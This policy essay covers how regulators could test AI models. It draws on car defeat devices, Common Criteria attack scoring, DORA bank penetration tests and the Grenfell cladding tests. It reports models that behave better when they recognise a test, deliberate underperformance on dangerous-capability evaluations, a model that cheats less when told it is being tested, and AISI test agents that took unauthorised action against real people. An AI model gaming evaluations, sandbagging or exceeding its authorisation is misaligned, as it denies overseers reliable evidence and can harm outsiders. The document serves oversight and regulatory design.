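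Anthropic examined the internal workings of the newer Claude Mythos 5.2 during automated safety audits. In 43% of transcripts, it found signs that awareness of a test had shaped a concrete choice, compared with 32–36% for three earlier models. The 43% figure comes from cheema (2026), who argues in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company should also have reported how the model's behaviour changed. That criticism is fair, because the figure could include many choices with no bearing on safety. A regulator would need to know how much worse the model behaves when it doesn't recognise a test.

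*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026), a small experiment by a pseudonymous researcher, measured this directly for one task. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when a sentence in the prompt said the task was part of a test of agents' behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same sentence made little difference (57% and 53%). The researcher stresses that the work took a couple of days and is very tentative. The design is still worth copying by regulators on a larger scale, because only the sentence about testing changed.

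### Treating the behaviour as a defeat device

Ferrara proposes applying the car industry's concept of a defeat device to AI. Under this definition, a model has one if it meets three conditions:

1. Some feature of the input distinguishes tests from ordinary use.
2. The model's behaviour changes with that feature, and neither the model nor its operator has declared this.
3. The change produces a better result on the test's stated criterion than the model achieves in ordinary use.

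Suppose a chatbot refuses 99% of requests for help with fraud in tests but only 90% in ordinary use. The gap of nine percentage points meets the third condition, but it doesn't prove the other two. Real customers may write in languages that the test left out, and Ferrara excludes models that just do worse on unfamiliar material. To prove the other two conditions, a tester would have to send the same requests with and without signs of a test. Ferrara suggests changing one type of sign at a time. Testers could do this through a model's ordinary public access, but nobody has validated the method, and it would miss any sign that they didn't think to vary.

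A "better result" can also mean a lower score. If a model does badly on purpose in a test of whether it can help build weapons, it may look safe enough to release.

The second condition contains a loophole. Ferrara reasonably wants to exclude a chatbot that openly refuses a request because it looks like an attack. But a developer could state in its documentation that its model behaves more cautiously under test conditions, and argue that the change was no longer concealed. Disclosure should reduce the penalty, but it shouldn't excuse the developer from dealing with the difference between the model's behavior in tests and in normal use.

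The comparison with cars is weakest on intent. Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote software that recognised the emissions test, whereas a model may acquire similar behaviour in training without anyone intending it. Ferrara classifies 30 documented cases, of which 19 emerged in training and 11 were engineered. The sample was chosen to fill out a classification, so it doesn't show how common either type is. The best-known experiment on emergent behaviour is open to dispute, because the researchers told the model about its training and the results varied considerably with the wording.

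Gasser and colleagues go further and argue that no human needs to study the test protocol or design the adaptation, because the model adapts by itself while evaluators are testing it. This is convincing for training, where a developer may reward a model for success on tasks that closely resemble tests, but less so for a finished model. An agent can change its approach during a task, but its weights normally stay the same, so it can't carry what it learned into later tests unless the developer retrains it. A law can restrict that retraining by forbidding developers to train on the regulator's prompts, except to repair failures the regulator has shown them.

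A ban on *deliberately* building a defeat device would cover an engineer who programmed a model to recognise the regulator's test, but not a developer whose model acquired the same behaviour in training, even though the danger to the public would be the same. A developer's own measurements would often be the best evidence of what it knew, so it could also protect itself by never measuring. Even the EU's car rules define a defeat device as a design element, a term that is hard to apply to behaviour nobody designed.

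The law could avoid this by separating repair from punishment. The authority could order a repair or restrict the model's use once a substantial gap was proven, regardless of intent. Developers would face fines for building the behaviour deliberately, releasing the model without disclosing a known gap, or skipping a comparison the law required. Ferrara favours strict liability for engineered devices but leaves the law on emergent ones to later work. Heavy fines for every emergent gap would discourage developers from looking for them, and METR found it reassuring that OpenAI had detected misbehaviour in its own model and shared the incidents.

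A repair order is also harder to enforce for AI than it was for cars. Volkswagen could remove the settings that engineers had written. Ferrara cites research in which similar behaviour in AI models survived further safety training, which could also make the behaviour harder to detect. If a developer can't show that a repair worked, using tests the developer hasn't seen, restricting the model is safer than accepting the developer's assurance.

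### Secret and rotating test sets

The most obvious defence against training on test questions is to keep them secret. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker* publishes results but withholds the benchmark questions to keep them out of training data. A regulator could also replace the questions after each round. China's question banks offer much less protection because the provider compiles them itself.

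Test prompts rarely stay secret after their first use. The tester has to send them to the model, and if the model runs on the developer's computers, the developer can record them. Signatories of the EU's Code of Practice promise not to train on evaluators' prompts without permission, but an outsider would struggle to detect a breach. The regulator could instead run the model on its own machines, but it would need access to the weights, such as the NSA would have under S.5061.

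Replacing the questions takes expert time. If writing and checking one question takes half an hour, a new set of 1,000 takes 500 hours, or about three months of one person's work. New questions also make it harder to compare results across years, since an easier set may raise a model's score. Running an older model on both sets helps correct for this.

Gasser and colleagues argue that withholding and updating tests is necessary but doesn't solve the underlying problem, because developers will adapt to each new test. They want every major evaluation framework to expire unless someone shows that it still measures what it should. They also list signs that a test is becoming less useful, such as a sudden jump to near-perfect scores, or scores that improve while results in real use don't. The expiry date is a good idea, but a regulator that adopts it still has to write new questions.

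### A worked example: 1% and 8%

Suppose a chatbot gives a forbidden reply to 10 of 1,000 published prompts (1%) and to 80 of 1,000 unseen prompts (8%). If the prompts are independent, the 95% confidence interval for the seven-point difference runs from about 5.2 to 8.8 percentage points, so chance is a very unlikely explanation. If the unseen prompts are 20 ideas worded 50 ways each, the uncertainty is much larger.

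A regulator that relied on the chatbot's 1% failure rate on the published prompts would underestimate its failure rate on the unseen prompts by a factor of eight.

When a model does better on published prompts than on unseen ones, the difference alone doesn't show the cause. The developer may have trained on the published prompts to pass the test. It may instead have tried in good faith to fix the weaknesses those prompts exposed, but the fix didn't carry over to other attacks. The published prompts may also have entered the training data by accident, or the unseen prompts may be harder.

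The regulator can rule out the last explanation by writing all 2,000 prompts first and drawing lots to decide which half to publish. The two halves are then equally difficult, apart from small chance differences, so a gap this large must come from publication. The regulator can also reword the published prompts. If failures then jump from 1% to 7%, the chatbot has mostly learned to refuse particular wordings.

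Even with a random split, the gap wouldn't prove that the developer meant to cheat. The 8% also wouldn't be the failure rate in ordinary use, because customers don't send prompts in the same proportions as testers. If the chatbot recognises both sets as tests and behaves better on both, the comparison won't reveal it, so a small gap between published and unseen prompts isn't evidence against a defeat device.

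### Testers who can depart from the protocol

A developer can't prepare for an attack that the tester hasn't thought of yet. The EU's road test for cars uses a similar idea by not fixing the route in advance.

Gray Swan's public contests show how this works on a large scale. Participants choose their own attacks, and the company hides which model they are attacking. In the November 2026 contest, 4,508 people sent 5.7 million messages and broke through a model's safeguards 157,308 times, or in 2.8% of attempts. About a quarter of the participants succeeded at least once. Attacks succeeded 0.3% of the time against the most resistant model and 11.4% of the time against the least resistant.

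Gray Swan has paid more than $1 million in prizes over 19 contests, which is affordable for a regulator. The bigger drawback is that results are hard to compare. Participants learn as they go, and a model that attracts the best attackers will look worse than an equally safe one that doesn't. Hiding the models' names helps spread the best attackers more evenly, but it doesn't stop participants from learning.

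A mandate could have testers spend part of their time on a common set of attacks, so that models can be compared, and the rest on whatever attacks they think are most promising. Developers don't need to know the attacks in advance if the law clearly states which outcomes are forbidden. For example, a bank whose chatbot must not reveal account details doesn't need to know how someone will ask for them. If the law leaves the forbidden outcomes vague, a developer could reasonably object that it can't know what it has to withstand.

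### Tests that resemble real use

A test that resembles ordinary use gives a model fewer signs that it is being tested. Testers can use realistic documents and working tools, and vary incidental details from test to test. Ferrara recommends changing the technical details of requests and the apparent identity of the user between runs.

Realism can be dangerous when the model is an agent. In July 2026 AISI tested agents on cybersecurity tasks with access to the open internet and some safety filters disabled. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) discloses that the agents took sustained, unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The technical paper, quoted in Willison's *Incident Report* (2026), counts 19 such instances across 122 attempts at two tasks. The actions failed, and AISI knows of no real-world harm, but a government tester had put outsiders at risk.

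CAISI now runs its coding tests offline and limits internet access in its cybersecurity tests to installing software and visiting approved websites. These restrictions make the tests safer and prevent agents from looking up answers, but they also make the tests less like ordinary use. A simulated internet with copies of common services would be a reasonable compromise, though it costs more to build and maintain. A law that requires realistic tests should also require containment and specify who pays if a test harms someone.

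However realistic a test is, it can't prove that the model failed to recognise it as a test. Models don't always mention when they recognise one, so testers would also need to examine the model's internal workings, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2. At present, testers usually have to rely on the developer for this or get unusually deep access to the model.

### Comparison with real use

The most direct way for a tester to check whether an AI model was prepared for its tests is to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in use. Fuel meters in cars allow the same comparison between fuel use in tests and on the road.

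The cheaper option is to send test prompts through ordinary customer accounts without telling the developer. This shows whether the public gets the same answers as the official testers. It doesn't help if the model detects the test from the prompts themselves, and the developer may close accounts that keep sending suspicious requests. The law would have to protect testers from liability for breaching the terms of service.

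The other way is to examine real conversations. These contain no artificial signs of a test, but they raise privacy problems, so an independent reviewer might have to work on the developer's premises with personal details removed. Finding rare failures also requires large samples. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in 10,000 conversations, a reviewer must examine about 30,000 to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. Automated graders can process that many, but when failures are this rare, most of the conversations they flag may be false alarms.

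For a fair comparison, the reviewer should also compare requests of the same kind in the test and in use, or copy real requests into the test and see whether the answers change. Most customers never ask a bank's chatbot for help with fraud, so the chatbot's overall failure rate will be far lower in use than in an adversarial test, even if it handles fraud requests worse in use.

METR notes that a traditional test before release can't establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because finding out requires deep access to the developer's internal systems. OpenAI answered questions from METR and gave details of some incidents, which is useful but depends on what the company chose to share. A legal right to see a random sample of records from internal use would be stronger than voluntary disclosure.

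### Secrecy and the right to contest a result

A developer that fails a secret test should be able to find out why, because the tester may have made a mistake. In the example with 80 failures, if an automated grader had wrongly flagged 20 harmless replies, the true failure rate would be 6%, and only someone who read the replies could discover this. The grader may also have missed harmful replies, so an appeal should recheck a sample of the passes too.

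CAISI suggests publishing transcripts for a representative sample of tasks and keeping the rest hidden. Even when transcripts must stay private, it suggests explaining how the evaluators configured and reviewed the tests. This lets outsiders check the method without revealing the whole test, but it is less helpful to a developer that failed on the hidden tasks.

If a model fails, the regulator could show the developer the failed prompts and the model's replies, then retire those prompts. In the example, writing 80 replacements would take about 40 hours, at half an hour each. If the developer appeals, an independent expert under a duty of confidentiality could inspect the full set of prompts. A developer might appeal repeatedly to collect prompts, so the law could require it to pay for the replacements when an appeal fails.

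The test criteria should be public from the start. A developer needs to know which outcomes count as failures and what the consequences are, but it doesn't need to see the prompts in advance. The secret reviews under Executive Order 14409 go too far because they hide the criteria as well as the prompts.

Developers can also want secrecy. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had the right to review the report before publication. METR says the review changed none of its conclusions, but it warns readers not to treat the work as formal oversight, because OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions that relied on confidential information. Under a mandate, the developer should be able to ask for the removal of trade secrets and details that would help attackers, but the regulator should get the full report and decide what to publish.

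## Setting how hard the testers must attack and what counts as a pass

When testers find nothing wrong with an AI model, the model may be safe, or the testers may have stopped too early. A clean report therefore means little unless the reader knows how hard the testers tried.

EU product security certificates state how strong an attacker the product can resist. EU financial law instead sets a minimum length for the test attack and minimum experience for the testers, and then requires the firm to plan repairs.

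### Five levels of attack

The certificates come from the EUCC, a scheme for products such as smart cards, payment terminals and the tachographs that record lorry drivers' hours. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2024/482* (2024) established the scheme. Certification is voluntary unless another law makes it compulsory. The scheme uses the Common Criteria, an international standard for evaluating security. A laboratory attacks the product, and a certification body decides whether to issue the certificate.

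The Common Criteria's evaluation manual, *CEM:2022* (2022), has five levels of vulnerability analysis, AVA_VAN.1 to AVA_VAN.5. The levels differ in how thoroughly evaluators search for vulnerabilities and in how difficult an attack the product must withstand. The manual measures this difficulty, which it calls attack potential, in points.

| Level | How evaluators search | Attacker the product must resist | A successful attack fails the product if it scores |
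| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Survey of public sources | Basic | Below 10 |
| 2 | Also an unstructured analysis of the design | Basic | Below 10 |
| 3 | A focused analysis that follows up areas of concern | Enhanced-Basic | Below 14 |
| 4 | A methodical analysis of all the design evidence | Moderate | Below 20 |
| 5 | As at level 4 | High | Below 25 |

At the two lowest levels, evaluators need to know only what appears in security bulletins and mailing lists. From level 3, they must also search conference papers and university theses. They write up each planned attack in enough detail for another evaluator to repeat it with an equivalent result, but they may also improvise. According to the manual, nobody can reproduce the moment when an experienced evaluator notices something odd, so it requires only that others be able to reach the same conclusion. Adversarial tests of AI could meet the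 same standard.

### Scoring an attack

Suppose a manufacturer wants a level 4 certificate for a firewall, which blocks unwanted network traffic. The evaluators find that the firewall lets forbidden traffic through when it receives a malformed message. They score the attack on five factors.

| Factor | Points | The firewall attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Time to find and carry out the attack | Up to a day 0, a week 1, two weeks 2, a month 4, two months 7, rising to 19 for more than six months | Three weeks: 4 |
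| Expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, experts in several fields 8 | Expert: 6 |
| Knowledge of the product | Public 0, restricted 3, sensitive 7, critical 11 | Documents shared under a confidentiality agreement: 3 |
| Access | Unlimited 0, easy (under a day) 1, moderate (under a month) 4, difficult (a month or more) 10 | Three weeks with a firewall: 4 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialised 4, bespoke 7, several bespoke types 9 | An extensive attack program: 4 |
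| Total | | 21 |

The firewall passes at level 4 because the attack scores at least 20. The evaluators record the weakness as a "residual vulnerability", meaning that only a stronger attacker could exploit it. At level 5, the firewall would fail because of the same attack.

The result depends on judgement, because evaluators often estimate what an attack would take instead of carrying out all of it. If a second evaluator thought two weeks would be enough, the total would be 19 and the firewall would fail at level 4. The Common Criteria manual states that its values are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. *Application of Attack Potential to Hardware Devices with Security Boxes* (2025), from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, adjusts them for products such as payment terminals. Anyone using these values should also check them against the manual's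 newest international edition, ISO/IEC's *Information security, cybersecurity and privacy protection* (2026).

The manual also shows how to score an attack that depends on luck. In its example, a computer system lets users choose a PIN of at least four digits, with no repeated digits and no runs such as 7654. That leaves 5,026 four-digit PINs. The terminal locks after repeated errors, which limits an attacker to at most 60 guesses an hour. Finding the PIN takes 2,513 guesses on average, or about 42 hours. A layman could do that without special equipment, so the attack scores 1 point and the system would fail at every level.

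### Paperwork and scope

Critics say that Common Criteria evaluation rewards good documents more than secure products. The standard's ready-made packages of requirements partly support this criticism. The Common Criteria's *Errata and Interpretation for CC:2022 (Release 1) and CEM:2022 (Release 1)* (2025) lists 24 components in the fourth of seven packages, and only one is the search for vulnerabilities. The others cover areas such as design documents, user manuals, development procedures and functional tests. The corrections run to 263 pages, and the standard's users' forum, CCUF (2026), reports "significant challenges" in having to apply them.

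The best reply is that documents improve the attack. An evaluator who has read the design can go straight to a complicated interface that an outsider might take months to notice. This justifies asking for the design, but it is a weaker defence of paperwork that wouldn't help an attacker. An AI mandate could judge each document it requires by whether it would help testers attack the model. A list of the model's safeguards and of earlier attacks, including failed ones, would help, while a description of the company's safety culture probably wouldn't.

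The other criticism is that manufacturers choose what evaluators examine. They write a "security target", which defines the product's boundaries, its claimed security functions, the conditions of use and the level of analysis. If the target assumes that only authorised staff can touch the device, evaluators may exclude attacks that require touching it. An AI developer could similarly have its chatbot tested only in English and with every filter switched on.

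The certificate's label can also mislead buyers. Under the EUCC, a product that passes at level 1 or 2 gets a certificate at "substantial" assurance, and one that passes at level 3, 4 or 5 gets a certificate at "high". If the firewall attack scored 19, the manufacturer could apply for level 3 instead of level 4 and still get a "high" certificate, even though an expert could break the product in two weeks.

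Defenders of the system point to protection profiles, which are standard sets of requirements for a type of product, such as passports or payment terminals. These profiles make it harder for a manufacturer to leave out an awkward function. Since December 2025, *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/2462* (2025) has also required ENISA to publish the security target behind every certificate. Publication helps a specialist who compares products, but it won't help a buyer who reads only the word "high". A law for AI should therefore set the minimum scope itself and require the certificate to state which attacks the testers tried.

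### Twelve weeks of attacks on a bank

Article 26 of the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires important financial firms to arrange attacks on their own live systems at least every three years, although their authority can change the interval. EU law calls this threat-led penetration testing. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2025/1190* (2025) contains the detailed rules.

They apply to systemically important banks, the central institutions that clear and record securities trades, the largest trading venues and insurers, and payment firms that handled more than €150 billion in each of the previous two years. Authorities can exempt a firm if its risks don't justify a test, and can add firms of other kinds.

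A small control team at the firm manages the exercise without telling the staff who defend its systems. An outside intelligence company first studies who might attack the firm and how. The control team then chooses at least three scenarios, such as a criminal gang trying to send fraudulent payments. Each scenario has agreed targets, called flags. The authority approves the scope, the intelligence report and the plan of attack.

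The attack itself must last at least 12 weeks. An external team needs a manager with five years' experience of such testing and at least two other testers with two years each. Together, they must have taken part in at least five earlier assignments. Article 27 also requires the testers to have a good reputation and insurance against misconduct and negligence. In exceptional circumstances, a firm that can't find a qualified team may hire a less experienced one, but it must reduce the added risk and record how it did so.

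Firms can use their own staff if the authority agrees, but they must hire outsiders for every third test. The most significant banks, which the European Central Bank supervises directly, must always use outsiders.

If the attackers get stuck, the control team gives them a "leg-up", such as a password or a connection to the internal network. Without this help, the attackers could spend all 12 weeks trying to get past a strong outer defence, and nobody would learn how much damage an intruder could do inside.

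After the attack, the testers and defenders write reports and replay the exercise together. The firm must then submit a remediation plan that gives, for each finding, the cause, the proposed repair, the expected completion date, the people responsible and the risk of leaving the weakness in place. The test has no pass mark, and the attestation the authority issues confirms only that the test followed the rules.

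Evidence that these tests make banks safer is harder to find. The European Commission draws on experience with TIBER-EU, an earlier framework from Europe's central banks, to justify details such as the 12-week minimum. But it gives no figures on how often attackers reached their flags or whether firms did better in their next test. It is reasonable to keep results secret until firms have fixed the weaknesses, but authorities could then publish totals. An AI regulator should publish such totals from the start, because without them nobody can tell whether its tests are worth the cost.

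### A certificate or a duty to fix

A graded certificate lets customers compare products and gives an authority a clear reason to refuse one. But it also gives the manufacturer a reason to do no more than meet the threshold. Car makers' carbon dioxide ratings became less reliable when fines and taxes began to depend on them. Common Criteria evaluators don't have to look for attacks beyond the chosen level, although they must report any they discover.

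Under DORA, a firm must repair the weaknesses testers find but does not lose its licence over them, so its staff have less reason to hide them. The European Commission encourages authorities not to let the officials who manage a test supervise the same firm during the test. But a bank also has a permanent supervisor that sees the repair plan and can act on it. Many AI developers have no equivalent supervisor, so for them a duty to fix what testers find could become as weak as the voluntary guidance under S.5061.

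Strict pass marks are a poor fit for today's AI models. Under the Common Criteria, a product fails if a single attack below the required score succeeds. In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, attacks succeeded against even the most resistant model in 0.3% of attempts. A law that allowed no successful attacks would either keep every model off the market or push testers towards attacks they expected to fail. For most weaknesses, it is therefore better to require a fix by a deadline.

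For the worst harms, a repair plan isn't enough. If testers can easily get a model to give usable help with a biological weapon, a promise to repair it within four months of release doesn't protect anyone in the meantime. If the developer publishes the model's weights, a later repair won't reach the copies that people have already downloaded. Holding back a new model is also much less disruptive than closing a bank, because customers don't yet depend on the model. The law should therefore require repair plans in general and forbid release while testers can still produce certain named outcomes.

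DORA's timetable would also need shortening, because a developer could replace the model before the deadlines pass. Defenders have up to ten weeks after the attack to submit their report, and the firm has another eight weeks to submit its plan once the authority accepts the reports.

### Scoring attacks on AI models

The Common Criteria's points could help a regulator decide which weaknesses must stop a release. Suppose someone practiced in jailbreaking spends two days getting a bank's chatbot to reveal account data, using public information and a laptop. The attack gets 1 point for time and 3 for expertise, and that total of 4 would fail the chatbot at every level. An attack that took an expert two months and required closely guarded knowledge of the model would score 24, and a regulator could reasonably treat it as less urgent.

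Standards bodies are already adapting the method to AI. In March 2026, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 27/WG 3's *Liaison Statement* (2026) reported a working draft of an attack-potential table for image recognition, covering uses such as face recognition and self-driving cars. The same group is also working to extend the Common Criteria to AI functions. A table for language models would have to address at least four problems.

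Attacks on chatbots are easy to copy. Once someone posts the wording of the 24-point attack online, a layman may be able to repeat it in minutes, and its score could fall to 0. Something similar happens with conventional software, so the Swedish Certification Body for IT Security's *Scheme Note 22* (2022) calls for a new search of public vulnerability databases if 30 days have passed since the last one.

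Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026) warn in *AI Security Priorities* that AI can also help attackers find vulnerabilities and launch attacks on a larger scale. If an AI agent let a layman carry out the firewall attack within a day, the attack would lose its points for time and expertise and most of its points for access. Its score would fall from 21 to 8 without any change to the firewall.

Language models also behave partly at random, so an attack may work only occasionally. As in the PIN example, testers can convert the odds of success into the effort an attacker would need. If a jailbreak works once in 1,000 tries and the developer closes an account after 20 suspicious requests, an attacker needs about 50 accounts on average. If the developer doesn't monitor accounts, a program could make all 1,000 tries in an afternoon. Testers should score an attack both with and without the developer's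 monitoring, because people who obtain the model's weights can run it unmonitored.

Finally, the points measure how hard an attack is but not how much harm it does. A 4-point attack that makes a chatbot swear matters much less than a 20-point attack that helps someone disable a hospital's computers. A regulator would need to rate harm separately.

### Writing minimum effort into an AI law

Experts in the field consider rules on how hard testers must attack a good use of resources. Gekker and colleagues drew on more than 20 leaders in industry, government and civil society to rank priorities for AI security. Specifications for top-tier red-teaming, matched to the abilities of real attackers, ranked second for cost-effectiveness but outside the top ten for importance. Three of the paper's authors work for Irregular, which sells red-teaming and, according to the paper, could gain a larger market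 from such specifications. Independent reviewers checked the paper with this conflict of interest in mind.

A law could set a minimum for each of these, leaving technical detail to a standard:

- **Working time.** DORA's 12 weeks is a period on the calendar. Three testers working full time for 12 weeks would put in 1,440 hours at 40 hours a week, but if each worked one eight-hour day a week, they would put in only 288. An AI law should state hours as well as weeks.
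- **Skill.** The team should include people who have broken similar models and a specialist in the harm under test. A jailbreaker without training in biology can't judge whether a model's instructions for growing a virus would work.
- **Access.** Testers should attack the complete product and also a version without filters or refusal training. They need the weights, or equivalent access on the developer's premises, if the developer plans to publish the weights or if their theft would be dangerous.
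- **Help when stuck.** The developer should have to provide leg-ups, such as the hidden instructions that steer a chatbot or an account with higher limits.
- **Automated attacks.** The law should set a minimum number of attempts or amount of computing power, since a few people can now direct programs that try thousands of variations.

The testers' report should give separate results for the complete product and the version without safeguards, because a filter may protect ordinary customers well but do nothing about a stolen copy of the model.

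Developers will object to the cost and the security risk, and both objections have some merit. In the earlier example, 11 teams could carry out 160 tests a year at three weeks each. At 12 weeks each, the same number of tests would require 43 teams. A regulator could use larger teams for shorter periods and reserve the full-length test for the most capable new models. To limit the risk of theft, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing the most sensitive material only to part of the audit team, on site and under strict confidentiality.

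Testers can also treat a minimum as a maximum and stop as soon as they have logged the required hours. Under DORA, the attack can end only when the testers, the control team, the intelligence company and the authority's test managers all agree. An AI law could also require testing to continue if the team finds a new serious weakness in the final week.

Giving testers time and access won't help if the developer decides what counts as success. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be able to set their own measures and criteria instead of just checking the company's. Their assurance levels usefully describe how much an auditor saw, but they differ from the Common Criteria's levels of vulnerability analysis. A high assurance level would justify more confidence in an AI audit's findings, but those findings could be that the model is dangerous.

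### Why there is no agreed threshold of acceptable risk

Ideally, a legislature would decide how much harm is tolerable and derive the pass mark from that. For a single kind of misuse, the expected harm is roughly:

expected harm = number of attempts × share that succeed × chance that a success leads to harm × size of the harm

Adversarial testers measure the second quantity, and only for the kinds of attack they tried. Two chatbots with the same test result can do very different amounts of harm if one gets far more malicious requests. If both comply with 0.1% of such requests, the one that gets 10,000 a month will give about 10 harmful replies, and the one that gets 10 million will give about 10,000.

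The third quantity is often the hardest to estimate. A chatbot's advice on fraud may add little to what a criminal can find elsewhere. Makers of safety harnesses can draw on many past falls, but there are hardly any past cases to learn from for a biological weapon, so experts can disagree enormously about how often a useful answer would lead to an attack.

Even with better data, someone would have to decide how much risk one group should bear for another's benefit, because the people who gain from a model, such as patients whose doctors use it, are often not the people its misuse would hurt. That decision is political, and so far the EU's Code of Practice leaves it to developers.

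The Common Criteria show that a threshold can be useful even if nobody can derive it from a tolerable level of harm. The boundaries at 10, 14, 20 and 25 points are conventions, but evaluators, manufacturers and buyers all know them. A legislature could likewise name a few severe outcomes and forbid release while testers can produce any of them with an attack scoring below 20. For lesser harms, it could require a repair plan with dates. The threshold would be somewhat arbitrary, so the authority should publish its reasons for it and review it regularly. Because attacks lose points as tools improve, the same threshold would also become harder to meet over time, and an unchanged model that passed in January could fail in June.

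## Making sure the version tested is the version used

Developers often change a model after testing, so customers use a version that no tester has attacked. A test is evidence about one item, in the form and surroundings in which the laboratory examined it. Applying the result to anything else requires a good reason to think the differences don't matter. The makers of three products used at Grenfell Tower, a London block of flats where a fire killed 72 people in June 2017, applied test results beyond what was tested without such a reason.

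### The fire rules for tall buildings

England's Building Regulations required outer walls to resist the spread of fire adequately. Government guidance, called Approved Document B, gave builders two ways to show this for buildings over 18 metres tall. They could use insulation of "limited combustibility", which excluded plastic foams, with outer panels rated Class 0 in British tests or Class B in European ones. Or they could use a wall design that had passed BS 8414, a test in which a laboratory sets fire to a large mock-up of the whole wall. A pass applied only to the combination of panels, insulation and fire barriers that was tested.

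EU law, which then applied in Britain, required the maker of a construction product to declare its performance and put the CE mark on it if a harmonised standard existed for the product. Neither the declaration nor the mark showed that a wall containing the product was safe, and for many products the maker could choose the sample that the laboratory tested. Architects and building inspectors relied heavily on voluntary certificates from the British Board of Agrément (BBA), a commercial certifier, and from Local Authority Building Control (LABC), which represents councils' building inspectors.

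### What the makers tested and what they sold

The fire spread mainly through the tower's cladding panels, Reynobond 55 PE, which had a core of polyethylene between two thin sheets of aluminium. Fabricators either riveted the panels flat or folded them into trays, called cassettes, and hung them on rails. *The testing and marketing of key products* (Moore-Bick, Akbor and Istephan, 2024), part of the public inquiry's final report, describes how the manufacturer, Arconic, had a French laboratory test both forms in December 2004. The riveted panels achieved Class B, though an Arconic manager later wrote that the company had got this result by "arranging" the system to pass. The laboratory stopped the cassette test after 850 seconds because the panels were releasing too much heat. Arconic dismissed that result as a fluke, didn't repeat the test at the time, and told customers that both forms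 were Class B.

Arconic gave the BBA the riveted result and withheld the cassette result, although its contract required it to disclose all its test data. The BBA's certificate of January 2008 covered both forms without distinction. It also stated that the panels "may be regarded as having a Class 0 surface", although the BBA had no British test of the version with the plain polyethylene core. The BBA missed the problem because it had agreed to assess the panel as it left the factory, not as it would be fixed to a building. The French laboratory had expressly limited the Class B rating to riveted panels, which should have prompted a question about cassettes. The panels on Grenfell Tower were cassettes, in a colour that the certificate didn't cover. The BBA learned of the failed test in November 2018, from an expert's report to the inquiry.

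Kingspan's K15, a phenolic foam, made up about 5% of the tower's insulation. In May 2005 it passed a BS 8414 test as part of a wall faced with cement-based boards that nobody would use on a real building. By September 2006 Kingspan was selling a different foam under the same name. It had changed the chemistry and perforated the foil covering, despite a warning from the foil's supplier that the holes would significantly alter how the foam burned. A wall with the new foam failed a fire test in December 2007, in what a Kingspan employee called a "raging inferno", and three more walls failed in 2008. Kingspan kept using the 2005 test to sell the new foam, and withdrew the test report only in October 2020.

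The BBA's certificate for K15, issued in October 2008, described the 2005 test without giving its date. It also stated, in wording Kingspan had proposed, that the product itself met the fire criteria, although those criteria apply only to whole walls. The BBA's only evidence for K15's Class 0 rating was tests of other products from 1991 to 2003. If it had insisted on a test of the foam then on sale, it would have discovered that Kingspan had no successful test of it.

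Most of the tower's insulation was Celotex RS5000. In its first BS 8414 test, in February 2014, flames rose over the top of the mock-up after 26 minutes. For a second test in May, Celotex used thicker outer panels and added fire-resistant magnesium oxide boards beside the temperature sensors that would decide the result. It hid the boards behind thinner panels to keep the surface fairly even, and the wall passed. The laboratory, BRE, left the boards out of its report. Celotex also left them out of its brochures, and advertised RS5000 as acceptable for buildings over 18 metres tall. LABC copied that claim, including a typing error, from a Celotex email into its certificate.

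Moore-Bick and colleagues conclude that the BRE employee in charge knew about the boards and left them out of the test report to help the client. Basic checks by others should still have revealed the boards. Nobody compared the finished mock-up with its drawings, and two of the employee's colleagues who reviewed the report didn't ask about a white layer visible in one of its photographs. UKAS, Britain's accreditation body, watched one of BRE's BS 8414 tests between 2012 and 2016 and has no record of watching any in the previous four years.

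After the fire, Celotex commissioned a test of a wall that matched the published description as closely as possible, and reports that the wall passed. The hidden boards may therefore have been unnecessary. But this wall didn't have plastic-cored aluminium panels like Grenfell's. In 2013 Celotex had privately put the chance of passing with such panels at under 50%, even with better fire barriers.

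Buyers could not tell from a product's name which foam they were getting. K15 kept its name when its foam changed, and RS5000 was an existing Celotex foam with a new name. A law on AI should therefore define a version by its contents.

### What has changed since the fire

In 2018 England banned combustible materials from the outer walls of new blocks of flats over 18 metres tall. Reform of testing has been slower, and the *Construction Products Reform White Paper* (2026) from the UK's housing ministry (MHCLG) is still a set of proposals. Current rules cover only about a third of construction products, according to Specification Online's *Government cracks down on unsafe and unregulated building products* (2026), and a new general safety requirement would extend checks to all of them.

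The law firm Gowling WLG says manufacturers that use certification schemes would have to disclose the tests they have done and anything that might affect a certificate's validity. This addresses Arconic's failure to disclose, but Arconic ignored a contractual duty to do so. The regulator's proposed power to demand test information should help more. Requiring laboratories to report every test, including abandoned ones, directly to the regulator would be safer still. Manufacturers would also have to take reasonable steps to meet legitimate requests for test information, according to Mills & Reeve, another law firm. That duty is relevant to Celotex, which had sent customers an abridged report without photographs.

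Inside Housing reports that the regulator would license all testing and certification bodies, and that the government would build public testing capacity. The law firm Pinsent Masons noted that the licensed bodies would still issue certificates, although the inquiry had recommended giving that job to the regulator. The EU has also replaced its construction products law, and SOCOTEC Building Control says the British plans aim to be consistent with it.

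### Four safeguards and their AI equivalents

A type examination covers one design, so EU law adds checks that later products match it. Under module C2, for example, a notified body takes finished products from the maker's site and tests them. Checking for a match should be easier with AI in one respect, because a developer can copy a model exactly, while batches of foam vary. The tester can compute a cryptographic hash of the tested files, a short code that changes if anyone alters a single character. An inspector can later compare it with the hash of the files on the developer's servers.

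The hash must cover the hidden instructions, tools, filters and settings as well as the weights, since all of these affect what the chatbot does. But matching files on a server don't prove that a particular customer's answers came from those files, so inspectors should also send some of the test prompts through ordinary accounts.

**Sample selection.** Celotex and Kingspan designed the walls that BRE burned in fire tests, and Meta chose which version of its Llama model to enter in a public ranking. An AI tester should instead take the model from the system that serves customers, on a date the developer doesn't know in advance. For a test before release, the tester can take the version the developer plans to launch and compare its hash with the released version's on launch day.

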